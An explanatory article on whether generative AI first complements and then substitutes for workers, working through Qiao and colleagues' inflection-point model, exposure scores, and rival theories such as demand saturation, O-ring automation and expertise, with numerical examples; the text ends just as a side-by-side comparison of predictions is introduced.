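# Does AI first help and then replace workers? Evidence from freelance work, translation, illustration and customer support

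## What it means for AI to complement or substitute for workers

Artificial intelligence can raise or lower demand for human work. A translator or programmer with a good AI tool finishes sooner, so the service gets cheaper and customers may buy more of it. The same tool may also let customers do without the translator or programmer. Economists had the same debate about earlier technologies such as looms, computers and industrial robots. A more recent idea is that AI can have both effects on the same occupation at different times, helping workers while it is mediocre and hurting them once it is good. Testing this idea requires a few terms, some of which people use loosely in everyday speech.

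### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking a quotation or repairing a login page. The *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007), from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or ought to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. How similar they must be is a matter of judgement. The classification groups translators and interpreters together, although software that handles written contracts well may be of little use in a courtroom. An employment figure for the whole group could therefore hide different trends for translators and interpreters.

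*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023), a study of one large freelance platform, uses "job" as such platforms do, to mean a single project that a client posts. An employee usually holds one job for years, while a freelancer may finish several in a month, so a fall in the number of jobs means something different in the two settings.

### Complement and substitute

AI complements an occupation when better or cheaper AI raises demand for its workers, and substitutes for the occupation when it lowers that demand. Demand here means the amount of their work that customers or employers want to buy at a given rate of pay. When it rises, workers get more hours, better pay or both.

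These definitions are based on the result for workers. Knowing that AI does part of a job isn't enough to tell the two apart, since that is true of both a spell-checker and a system that lets one clerk do the work of ten. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI took over 90 percent of a job, everyone would move to the remaining 10 percent. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, considers a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents. The lawyer has more time for strategy and for the client's aims, the service improves, its price falls, and demand for it might grow. With the same division of work between lawyer and machine, law firms need more lawyers than before if clients want a great deal more legal advice at the new price. If clients want roughly as much advice as before,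 firms need fewer lawyers, each of whom spends the day on the interesting tenth of the old job.

The words "augment" and "automate" describe what happens to tasks, so they don't settle whether AI complements or substitutes for workers either. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) distinguishes technology that makes workers more productive at their existing tasks, such as a better drill, from technology that takes over tasks and technology that creates new tasks for people. New tasks can raise wages considerably, while better tools typically have small effects on wages, so the paper advises against calling everything that complements labour "augmenting".

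### A worked example

Suppose freelance web designers charge $50 an hour and a small website takes 20 hours, so it costs $1,000. Customers order 100 sites a month, which comes to 2,000 hours of paid work. Then an AI tool cuts the time per site to 10 hours. Because the designers compete, the price also halves, to $500. Whether the designers as a group now work more or less depends on how many sites customers order at the lower price.

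If orders had stayed at 100, the designers would have lost 1,000 hours of work to AI. This loss is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for workers from using AI in their place. Each additional site that customers order because of the lower price adds 10 hours of work. This gain is the productivity effect, the rise in demand for workers because AI makes their service cheaper or better. The two effects cancel out at 200 orders.

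The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by one percent. If the price falls from $1,000 to $500 and the elasticity stays constant, the number of orders is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity.

| Price elasticity | Sites ordered at $500 | Hours lost on the first 100 sites | Hours gained from extra sites | Total hours (2,000 before AI) |
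|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 1,000 | 410 | 1,410 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 1,000 | 1,830 | 2,830 |

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives a general rule for how productivity affects employment. Suppose workers produce *A* units per hour at an hourly wage *w*, and customers buy *D(p)* units at price *p*. In a competitive market the price equals the labour cost of one unit, *p = w/A*, and the trade needs *L = D(p)/A* hours of labour. If *A* rises by one percent while wages stay the same, the price falls by one percent and sales rise by ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit also takes one percent less labour, so hours change by about ε − 1 percent. Employment therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Bessen's historical example of growth is cotton textiles. During the nineteenth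 century output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry came to need more than three times as much labour as at the start, before its long decline.

The arithmetic depends on two assumptions that may well fail for AI. One is that designers pass the saving on to customers. If they could keep charging $1,000, orders would stay at 100 and hours would fall to 1,000, but their total income would not change, and they would earn $100 for each hour worked. Hours can therefore fall without earnings falling, at least until competitors undercut the old price.

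The more serious assumption is that every website still needs a designer. Bessen's formula covers technology that makes workers more productive, not machines that replace them completely. If 100 of the 283 customers in the bottom row of the table made their sites with AI alone, designers would keep 183 sites and 1,830 hours of work. That is fewer hours than they had before the tool existed, even though demand for websites has grown sharply. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) explores this situation in a simulated labour market where AI workers compete with people for positions. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, which is above Bessen's threshold, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8 it rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms grew enough to take on the AI workers without dismissing many people. AI ended up with about a third of the work in every case.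 These results come from a model and are not a forecast, but they show that an elasticity above 1 does not guarantee that jobs will be protected once AI can fill a whole position.

According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), demand for an occupation grows when customers are sensitive to price and technology is a poor replacement for its workers. Both conditions must hold, and the second can change quickly as AI improves. A chatbot that helps copywriters draft marketing text may write the text without them a version or two later.

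### Exposure

The price elasticity of demand for illustration or legal advice is hard to find, so researchers have mostly started with exposure, which is easier to score. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. The scores that later work cites most come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They had people and the language model GPT-4 (an AI system that reads and writes text) rate the work listed in O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. A task is directly exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. A task gets half credit in the main score if saving that much time would require extra software built around the model. By this measure, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent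 were in occupations with at least half.

Eloundou and colleagues stated that their exposure measure does not separate effects that help labour from those that displace it. The web designer example above shows why it cannot. AI halves the time per site in all three rows of the table, so the occupation's exposure is the same in each, but total hours range from 1,410 to 2,830.

Real occupations show the same thing. The human raters put interpreters and translators at 76.5 percent on the strictest version of the score, and web and digital interface designers at 100 percent on the most generous version, which gives full credit for software that does not yet exist. Because the versions differ, these scores don't show which occupation is more exposed, but each ranks near the top of its list. Yet on the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied, translators' work and earnings fell after ChatGPT's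 release, while those of web developers, whose trade is closely related to web design, rose.

Exposure still has some value as a guide. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tracked exposure to AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. For a whole occupation, though, the effect depends on both the average exposure and how it is spread across tasks. Concentration in a few tasks can offset some of the loss. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the theory and evidence in *AI and jobs* and still judged it unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers. OpenAI, whose researchers co-wrote the 2023 scores, takes a similar view in *The AI Jobs Transition Framework*, which adds two factors to exposure, the elasticity of demand and how much the work needs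 a human being.

The scores are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposures that diverged 3.6-fold. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) re-rated the O\*NET tasks with seven models and traced the largest difference from the 2023 scores to the credit given for software that does not exist yet, which no data can settle. Actual use also differs from exposure. In March 2026 Anthropic compared the share of tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the share for which people were using its own model, Claude, at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, these shares were 94 percent and 33 percent.

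### Measuring the effect

To measure AI's effect on an occupation, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They usually use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in that occupation with changes in a group that AI has barely affected. In an invented example, translators on a platform averaged 10 jobs a month before a chatbot came out and 7 afterwards, while construction designers went from 8 to 7. The designers lost one job a month for other reasons, perhaps a weak economy, so subtracting that from the translators' loss of three leaves an estimated effect of two lost jobs. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot, so researchers usually check whether they moved together beforehand. Qiao and colleagues, who used construction designers as their comparison, found no significant divergence in the months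 before ChatGPT. Other data have failed this check. The Brookings Institution's *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites work in which job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the gap opened in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when interest rates were rising.

A before-and-after comparison also needs a dividing date, and there are two candidates in 2022. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which make pictures from written descriptions, opened to the general public in the middle of that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it had about 100 million users within a couple of months. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* treats these launches as natural experiments, meaning events that sort people into affected and unaffected groups much as an experimenter would. The tools appeared abruptly, and their makers did not time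 the launches to suit the market for illustration or proofreading. The dividing date is less clear for translators, since machine translation was in commercial use years earlier, but in 2022 general-purpose tools became better and more people had access to them.

Qiao and colleagues derived the prediction to be tested from a model of competing freelancers. They predict that AI at first complements an occupation, with each improvement in AI raising demand for its workers. Once AI performance passes a level they call the inflection point, AI substitutes for the occupation, and each further improvement lowers that demand.

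## The model in which AI helps an occupation up to a point and then hurts it

Qiao and colleagues built their model to explain why the same chatbot seemed to hurt translators and help web developers. The first draft dates from 2023. A conference paper, *AI and Freelancers* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2025), gives the formulas for price and revenue in full. The journal version appeared in 2026 in the Journal of Management Information Systems, where Zwass's *Editorial Introduction* (2026) points out that each kind of labour market has its own inflection point.

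### Two effects in one market

It is a Cournot model, named after the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Several sellers of the same product each choose how much to sell, and the price falls as their total sales rise. Here the sellers are *n* identical freelancers in one occupation, and the product is a freelance job.

AI enters the model as a single number, *a*, the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete successfully. This is a stricter measure than exposure, which also counts tasks that AI only speeds up. A job costs a freelancer *c* without AI and (1 − *a*)*c* with it, so a higher *a* makes each job cheaper to do. It also makes clients less dependent on freelancers. The price of a job is

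*p = S(a) − b × (total jobs)*

where *S(a)*, the market potential, is the price at which even the keenest client would give up on hiring anyone, and *b* is how far the price has to drop to sell one more job. *S(a)* falls as AI improves, because clients who know how to use AI start doing the work with it themselves.

Qiao and colleagues also assume that *S(a)* falls faster and faster, and their model depends heavily on this assumption. They argue that satisfied users recommend AI to others, that know-how spreads between businesses, and that software firms build specialised tools for an occupation once AI is good enough at its work.

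### Where the peak comes from

A freelancer who does *q* jobs makes a profit of *q* times the margin, which is the price minus the cost of a job. Taking on one more job earns that margin but pushes the price down by *b* on each of the *q* jobs. The freelancer therefore stops adding jobs when the margin has shrunk to *bq*:

*S(a) − b × (total jobs) − (1 − a)c = bq*

All *n* freelancers are alike, so total jobs equal *nq*. Putting that in and solving for *q* gives

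*q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]*

Profit is the margin *bq* on each of *q* jobs, or *bq²*.

Since *b* and *n* stay fixed, the number of jobs depends on the gap between the market potential and the cost of a job. A small improvement in AI lowers the cost at the rate *c* and the market potential at the rate −*S′(a)*, where *S′(a)* is the slope of *S(a)*. Each freelancer gets more jobs as long as the cost falls faster than the market potential, and fewer once the market potential falls faster. Jobs peak at the inflection point, where the two rates are equal and *S′(a) = −c*. Profit peaks there too because it depends on AI only through *q*.

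The condition does not include *n* or *b*, so a crowded occupation and a small one reach the peak at the same level of AI if they have the same *c* and *S(a)*. The result also does not depend on Cournot competition, since Qiao and colleagues get the same inflection point from a second model in which freelancers compete by setting prices.

For example, suppose *S(a)* = 100 − 60*a*², *c* = 40, *b* = 1 and there are four freelancers. The slope of *S(a)* is −120*a*, which equals −40 at *a* = 1/3.

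| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost per job | Price per job | Jobs per worker | Profit per worker | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 52 | 12 | 144 | 624 |
| 1/3 | 26.7 | 40 | 13.3 | 178 | 533 |
| 2/3 | 13.3 | 25.3 | 12 | 144 | 304 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |

Work starts to decline here while people still do two thirds of the tasks. The 2023 draft's definitions might suggest otherwise, since they put an occupation in a honeymoon phase when AI can do some of its tasks to the required standard, and in a substitution phase when AI can do all of them. But the draft added that organisations differ in how well they use AI, so an occupation can be in one phase for some clients and in the other for the rest. Once enough clients have left, freelancers lose more from those departures than they gain from faster work.

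The bottom row looks odd for the opposite reason. AI can do all the work, yet each freelancer still sells eight jobs. The freelancers have no costs and resell AI's output to clients who have not learned to use AI themselves.

### Falling prices and earnings

The price in the table drops in every row, including the stretch where freelancers are doing better. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Substituting *q* back into the price equation gives

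*p = [S(a) + n(1 − a)c] / (n + 1)*

and both terms in the brackets shrink as AI improves. Before the inflection point the price falls mainly because competing freelancers pass on their lower costs. Afterwards the loss of clients matters more, but anyone who sees only the freelancers' rates sees a decline in both phases.

Revenue, the money a freelancer takes in, is hardly a better guide. Qiao and colleagues prove that revenue falls whenever AI is past the inflection point, but they note that it need not rise before then. Under some further assumptions about *S(a)*, revenue peaks before the inflection point. In the example, it peaks when AI can do about 1.6 percent of the tasks. From there until *a* = 1/3, freelancers' revenue falls while their job counts and profits rise. A drop in rates or earnings on a real platform can therefore occur in either phase, and the number of jobs is a better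 indicator.

Even that figure can mislead when AI improves in large steps. Suppose a new release raised *a* from 0 to 0.6. Jobs per worker would rise from 12 to about 12.5, so a before-and-after comparison would show a gain, even though AI had passed the inflection point and the next release would reduce jobs per worker. A fall is more informative, because in this model an improvement can lower jobs per worker only if it leaves AI past the inflection point.

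If *c* consists mostly of the freelancer's own time, as it would for a translator with a laptop, hours of work fall from the start. At *a* = 1/3 each freelancer does 13.3 jobs that take two thirds as long as before, so the total time is equal to 8.9 old jobs instead of 12. The freelancer is still better off in the model, because revenue has fallen by 91 while the cost of the work has fallen by 124. But most of that saving is free time, and a freelancer who can't sell the free hours to somebody else has less money than before, even in the phase when AI helps according to the model.

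### How much the shape of *S(a)* decides

Qiao and colleagues add two conditions, which the conference paper describes as technical assumptions "to avoid non-interesting cases". The slope of *S(a)* must be gentler than *c* when AI can do nothing, and steeper than *c* when AI can do everything. The first condition amounts to assuming that the earliest improvements in AI help workers, and the second to assuming that the last ones hurt them. Because *S(a)* is a smooth curve, its slope must equal *c* somewhere in between, and the assumption that *S(a)* falls ever faster guarantees that this happens only once.

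The proof is correct, but its premises already contain most of the conclusion. Other curves for market potential show how much the conclusion depends on those premises. In each row below, market potential starts at 100 and ends at 40, with the same costs and the same four freelancers. Only the path between those values differs.

| How clients turn to AI | *S(a)* | Jobs at *a* = 0 | At 1/3 | At 2/3 | At 1 |
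|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster and faster | 100 − 60*a*² | 12 | 13.3 | 12 | 8 |
| At a steady rate | 100 − 60*a* | 12 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 8 |
| Quickly, then more slowly | 40 + 60(1 − *a*)² | 12 | 8 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Slowly, quickly, then slowly | 100 − 60(3*a*² − 2*a*³) | 12 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 8 |

With a steady loss of clients, there is no complement phase. In the third row, AI hurts freelancers first and helps them a little at the end. The last row follows the S-shaped curve along which new technologies often spread. Its complement phase is short and ends at *a* = 0.13. Beyond *a* = 0.87, jobs begin to recover because nearly all the clients who were going to leave have left, and those who remain benefit from the lower price.

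The arguments for an accelerating loss seem to fit early adoption best. Adoption by word of mouth speeds up while most clients haven't heard about AI, and slows down once they have. The arguments are also about time, whereas *S(a)* is a function of how good AI is, and a loss that accelerates over time need not accelerate as AI improves.

The cost term, (1 − *a*)*c*, also implies that each task AI takes over saves the same amount. If AI does the quick and easy tasks first, the savings start small and grow later, when it takes over the laborious ones. That could delay the inflection point or, if the savings grew as fast as the loss of clients, remove it.

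Nobody has measured *S(a)* for any occupation, and the 2023 draft calls the framework qualitative. It gives no date or level of *a* at which AI starts to hurt translators or programmers. It does provide the comparison that matters, between the cost AI saves and the business it takes away, and the warning about prices and earnings.

### Newcomers, new tasks and slow clients

The number of freelancers is fixed in the model. But a tool that makes the work easier also makes it easier to take up, and Qiao and colleagues mention lower barriers to entry as one likely effect of language models. If one newcomer joins the four freelancers in the example, each of the five gets 11.1 jobs at *a* = 1/3. That is fewer than the 12 each had before AI, even though the market has grown from 48 jobs to almost 56.

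Departures can distort the average in the other direction, raising it while the total falls. If one of the four quits at *a* = 2/3, the remaining three do 15 jobs each, which is more than at the peak, even though the market has shrunk to 45 jobs. The total number of jobs in an occupation is therefore a safer measure than the average per worker, because it barely depends on *n* when *n* is large. All else equal, going from 1,000 freelancers to 2,000 would raise the total by about 0.05% and cut the average in half.

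Real freelancers also differ from one another. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release about a study in the journal Organization Science, reports that high earners suffered the steepest declines in both work and pay. An occupation's inflection point may therefore be only an average across workers whom AI affects differently.

The model also leaves out new tasks, which Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo argue can do more for wages than better tools. This omission matters for the paper's boldest claim. Qiao and colleagues write that once AI has crossed an occupation's inflection point, it "cannot go back unless there is a major downgrade", for instance because of safety rules or regulation. Two successive improvements in AI could therefore help workers twice, hurt them twice, or help and then hurt them, but could never hurt and then help them. Data could refute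 this claim, but none of the markets they studied on a freelance platform showed harm followed by help.

The claim holds, though, only if the occupation stays the same while AI improves. Suppose AI can do 40 percent of a translator's tasks, just past the peak in the example. Clients then come to expect a quarter more work in each job, perhaps advice on how people in another country will receive a campaign, and AI can do none of the extra work. Its share of the job drops to 32 percent, which is back below the inflection point, even though AI has not become any worse. The extra work also raises *c*, which moves the inflection point further away. The model leaves out the empirical question of whether occupations change this much, and quickly enough to matter.

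The model also assumes that everyone adjusts at once, but the 2023 draft suggests that web developers could use ChatGPT immediately while employers needed a while to judge whether it could replace a translator. If costs fall before clients react, jobs can rise and then fall after a single improvement in AI. Suppose *a* goes from 0 to 1/3 and stays there. Jobs per worker jump to 14.7 while clients still behave as before, then settle at 13.3 once clients adjust. On a chart this would look like a complement phase followed by a substitution phase, although AI has only reached the inflection point, not passed it. The order of events is therefore not enough to tell whether the decline comes from slow clients or from AI passing the inflection point. If slow clients are the cause, jobs should keep drifting down between releases of new AI models, whereas if AI has passed the inflection point, the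 declines should follow the releases.

### Chess

Chess may be the only activity in which people have watched the whole sequence. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the shock led Kasparov to invent "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. The first event was held in León, Spain, in June 1998. For some years the human player clearly contributed to the team, even without being a grandmaster. In 2005 amateurs who were unusually good at working with chess software won an online tournament that was also open to grandmasters.

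By November 2013 the advantage of human-computer chess teams was in doubt. The Marginal Revolution blog post *What are humans still good for?* (2013) drew on a discussion among computer-chess enthusiasts. Some of them thought that people no longer added anything to the team at ninety minutes per game, but still did when given a day for each move. In 2017 a program playing alone won a tournament open to all, and the best human-computer team came third. That year Kasparov still maintained that a good operator with a computer could beat the strongest machine. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that engines such as Stockfish and AlphaZero eventually became too good for people to contribute to tactics or strategy, and that human error was often to blame when a team lost.

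The evidence is thin, consisting of enthusiasts' opinions and one tournament result, and players of slow correspondence chess say they still contribute something. Still, the rough order matches the model's. At first the person and the machine together beat either alone, and later the person made the machine's play worse. Judging by the disagreement over ninety minutes and a day per move, the turning point seems to have come earlier for fast games than for slow ones, a difference the model leaves out. It might also come earlier for an urgent translation than for one with a month's deadline.

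Chess is a poor guide to jobs, however. These contests measured whether a person made the team stronger, and nobody made hiring decisions based on the results. Professional players have also kept their audience. TechSpot describes how Magnus Carlsen, still first on the rating list, has moved towards faster games and a format with shuffled starting positions, where memorised computer analysis is of little use. Stafford argues from chess, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, that the effects of such machines depend on what people value. Computers can replace grandmasters for finding the best move in a difficult position, but not for spectators who want to watch two people compete.

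## Theories that predict a different path

In Qiao and colleagues' inflection-point model, an occupation's work rises and then falls because AI becomes good enough for clients to manage without the worker. Other economists' theories focus on customers' needs, how tasks fit together, the training a job requires, or the amount of capital in the economy. Some of these theories also predict a rise and then a fall, so observing that pattern is not enough to confirm the inflection-point model.

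### Demand saturation

By Bessen's rule, better technology adds jobs while the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and removes them once it is below 1. The elasticity changes because people have many uses for a product and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes per person. As the price falls, the family buys a second set for each person, and then curtains. Once cloth is so cheap that the family has all of these, a further price cut leads it to buy hardly any more.

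The web designers from the earlier example could go through the same sequence. Suppose there are 200 possible customers a month, and the most each would pay for a small site is spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. Designers charge $50 an hour, and every site still needs a designer.

| Hours per site | Price | Sites ordered | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1,500 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 20 | $1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
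| 10 | $500 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 5 | $250 | 175 | 875 |

Hours peak and then decline, even though orders keep growing and no customer has replaced a designer with AI. In the inflection-point model, by contrast, clients eventually give freelancers fewer jobs.

Bessen fitted this kind of demand curve to three American industries and very roughly estimated that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Faster technical progress does not explain the job losses. According to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising in the nineteenth century and when it was falling in the late twentieth.

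As in the earlier example, this reasoning stops holding once customers can make their sites with AI alone. Bessen thought machines rarely replace an occupation's workers completely. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. That record comes from machines that mostly did part of a job, so it is weak evidence about software that can finish a small project alone.

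Saturation also tends to be slow. Employment in cotton textiles grew for most of a century before it began to fall, and Bessen did not expect elasticities to change very quickly over the next ten or twenty years. If an occupation loses work within months of a chatbot's release, saturation is an unlikely explanation unless prices fell sharply all at once.

### O-ring automation

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a single job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one task done badly can ruin the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer named this kind of production in 1993 after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

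Suppose a worker has six hours a day to divide among research, drafting and checking. Each hour spent on a task adds one point to its quality, and output is the three quality scores multiplied together. Two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units, which the firm sells for $10 each. The firm can also rent a machine for any task at $200 a day. With one machine, the worker spends three hours on each remaining task. With two, the worker spends all six hours on the last task. The table shows what the firm earns after paying for machines but before paying the worker.

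| Machine quality | No machines | One machine | Two machines | Three machines, no worker | Most the firm would pay the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $80 | −$20 | −$160 | −$520 | $80 |
| 3 | $80 | $70 | $140 | −$330 | $140 |
| 4 | $80 | $160 | $560 | $40 | $520 |
| 5 | $80 | $250 | $1,100 | $650 | $450 |
| 6 | $80 | $340 | $1,760 | $1,560 | $200 |
| 7 | $80 | $430 | $2,540 | $2,830 | $0 |

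At quality 3, renting one machine would lose the firm $10 a day, but renting two would gain it $60. The firm therefore goes straight from no machines to two, even if the machines have improved gradually. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption. The worker also becomes much more valuable, because they can spend the full day on the last task, which multiplies the value of everything the machines produce.

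The last column assumes the firm has one contract to fill, so the worker is worth the difference between the best result with a worker and the best result without one. That difference peaks at quality 4, then shrinks as the all-machine option improves. The worker still has a full-time job at quality 6 but has no job at quality 7. Pay could therefore fall before the job disappears, although Gans warns in the essay for EIG that the effect on wages is hard to predict once full automation becomes credible.

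Firms have another reason to automate a job's last tasks all at once. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay from the newsletter aleximas, gives an example in which automating one task costs $10 million. If the worker still has to do 19 other tasks, the firm keeps paying the salary. If this is the last task, automating it also saves the salary, so the same investment is worth far more. A reader of the essay concluded that workers in such jobs would become increasingly valuable until firms suddenly stopped needing them.

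In other models too, automation arrives in clumps. In *Workflows and Automation*, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks a machine can't do. Automating the first few tasks therefore changes little, and automating the rest changes more. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a firm may hand AI a whole chain of neighbouring steps, including some that people do better. This fits existing patterns of AI use, in which AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it. These patterns are evidence that adoption happens in clumps, but not yet that jobs end suddenly.

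The weak point of the O-ring account is its assumption that the job stays in one piece. A worker who loses two of three tasks to automation spends the whole day on the third, but the firm could instead merge what is left of three jobs and keep one person. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* models this choice. In the model, automation splits a job when the machine has standard interfaces, and may widen it when running the machine requires knowledge the worker already has. Clients seem to be regrouping work. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that AI-related postings on the freelance platform Upwork combine tasks that clients less often requested together before generative AI.

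The example also overstates the benefit of focus for most kinds of work, because it assumes that tripling the time spent on a task triples its quality. The number of workers still depends on demand. At quality 3, a worker with two machines produces 54 units instead of 8, and customers may not want almost seven times as much.

### Expertise

Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), argue that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. They assume that every worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do. Some tasks require special knowledge or training, which the paper calls expertise, while almost anyone can do the others. If software takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If software takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify and enter the occupation,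 so employment rises and pay falls.

The same task can count as simple in one occupation and expert in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading in *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on the same theory. Proofreading is a side task for a professor but a skill that an editorial assistant is paid for. The same AI proofreader could make the professor's remaining work more valuable and open the assistant's job to people with less training.

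Their main historical example is two kinds of clerk who did mostly routine tasks that computers could take over. The figures come from US census and survey records in the IPUMS database, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 to 2018 | Change | Hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, including bookkeepers | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 to $18.17 | +39% |
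| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 to $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving people with the difficult reconciliations. In inventory work, computer systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and price calculations, which had required training, and people were left to count stock and fill shelves. A score for how much of the work computers could do would not have shown that the remaining work was harder in the first case and simpler in the second.

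Autor and Thompson compared the task lists of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018 to see whether the pattern holds more widely. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's expertise went with an 18 percent rise in wages, and employment tended to move the other way.

They then tried to isolate the effect of automation by calculating how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The calculated change predicted wages well. It predicted employment only after they dropped four occupations with extreme job losses. With those occupations included, the estimate was close to zero. Dropping occupations partly because of the outcome being studied is hard to justify, so the theory has better support for pay than for employment.

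Demand could also explain much of what happened to the clerks. Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerks may have become so productive that they saturated the demand for their work. Their model rules this out only by assuming an elasticity above 1. Inventory clerks worked through the boom in online retail, which could have raised demand for their work. Pay is harder to explain this way, because weaker demand should have lowered accounting clerks' wages and stronger demand should have raised inventory clerks' wages, and the opposite happened. But the wage figures are averages for whoever held the job in each year. If the least qualified accounting clerks left, the average would rise even if nobody got a raise.

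The theory has no fixed sequence for an occupation, because AI may remove either expert or simple tasks first. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems took much of the thinking out of warehouse work while the company hired on a huge scale. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades, and the remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid. In that case, employment would rise and then fall, much as in the inflection-point model, but pay would fall first and rise later.

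### Automation against capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the whole economy instead of one occupation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology advances, machines can do more of these tasks. The tasks are complements, so abundant machine work cannot easily make up for a shortage of human work.

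At first automation raises wages, because output grows and people are the bottleneck in everything machines can't do. As automation continues, the same number of workers are left with fewer tasks. Past a certain threshold those tasks no longer employ everyone, and the remaining workers have to compete with machines, earning only what it would cost to use a machine instead. Building more machines pushes wages back up by making human work scarce again, so wages depend on whether automation or the accumulation of capital is faster.

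If a unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally productive in tasks that machines can do, the model's equations imply that human work stops being scarce when the share of such tasks reaches *K/(K + L)*, where *K* is the number of units of capital and *L* the number of units of labour. The table uses one unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and the wage before automation is 1.

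| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 units of capital | Wage with 8 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With four units of capital, the wage is back at its starting level when machines can do 80 percent of tasks, even though people still do a fifth of the tasks and total output is five times as high. If the economy had doubled its capital by then, the wage would be 2.8.

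Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, and wages keep rising. In the two AGI scenarios, full automation arrives within twenty or five years, and wages collapse as it approaches. In the fourth, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover once capital has caught up. Qiao and colleagues rule out this sequence of harm followed by recovery for a single occupation unless AI gets worse.

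The baseline model has only one kind of worker, one wage and no unemployment, so it is a poor guide to any particular occupation. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) distinguish workers AI can replace, workers who build it and workers who only use it. Once AI is productive enough to compete with the replaceable workers, their wages fall even while total output rises, and AI displaces them gradually as it becomes more productive. Translators could therefore be losing pay while the average wage in the economy goes up. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, they similarly find that a shrinking group of stars earns more while most workers lose.

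The model still gives a reason not to treat falling pay in an occupation as proof that AI has improved at that work. If AI displaces many people elsewhere, some of them will look for jobs in occupations where AI has not improved at all, and wages there may fall too.

### The predictions side by side

Where a theory distinguishes job volume from hours or employment, job volume means the number of projects clients order. Several entries are conditional because the theories do not specify every factor, usually demand.

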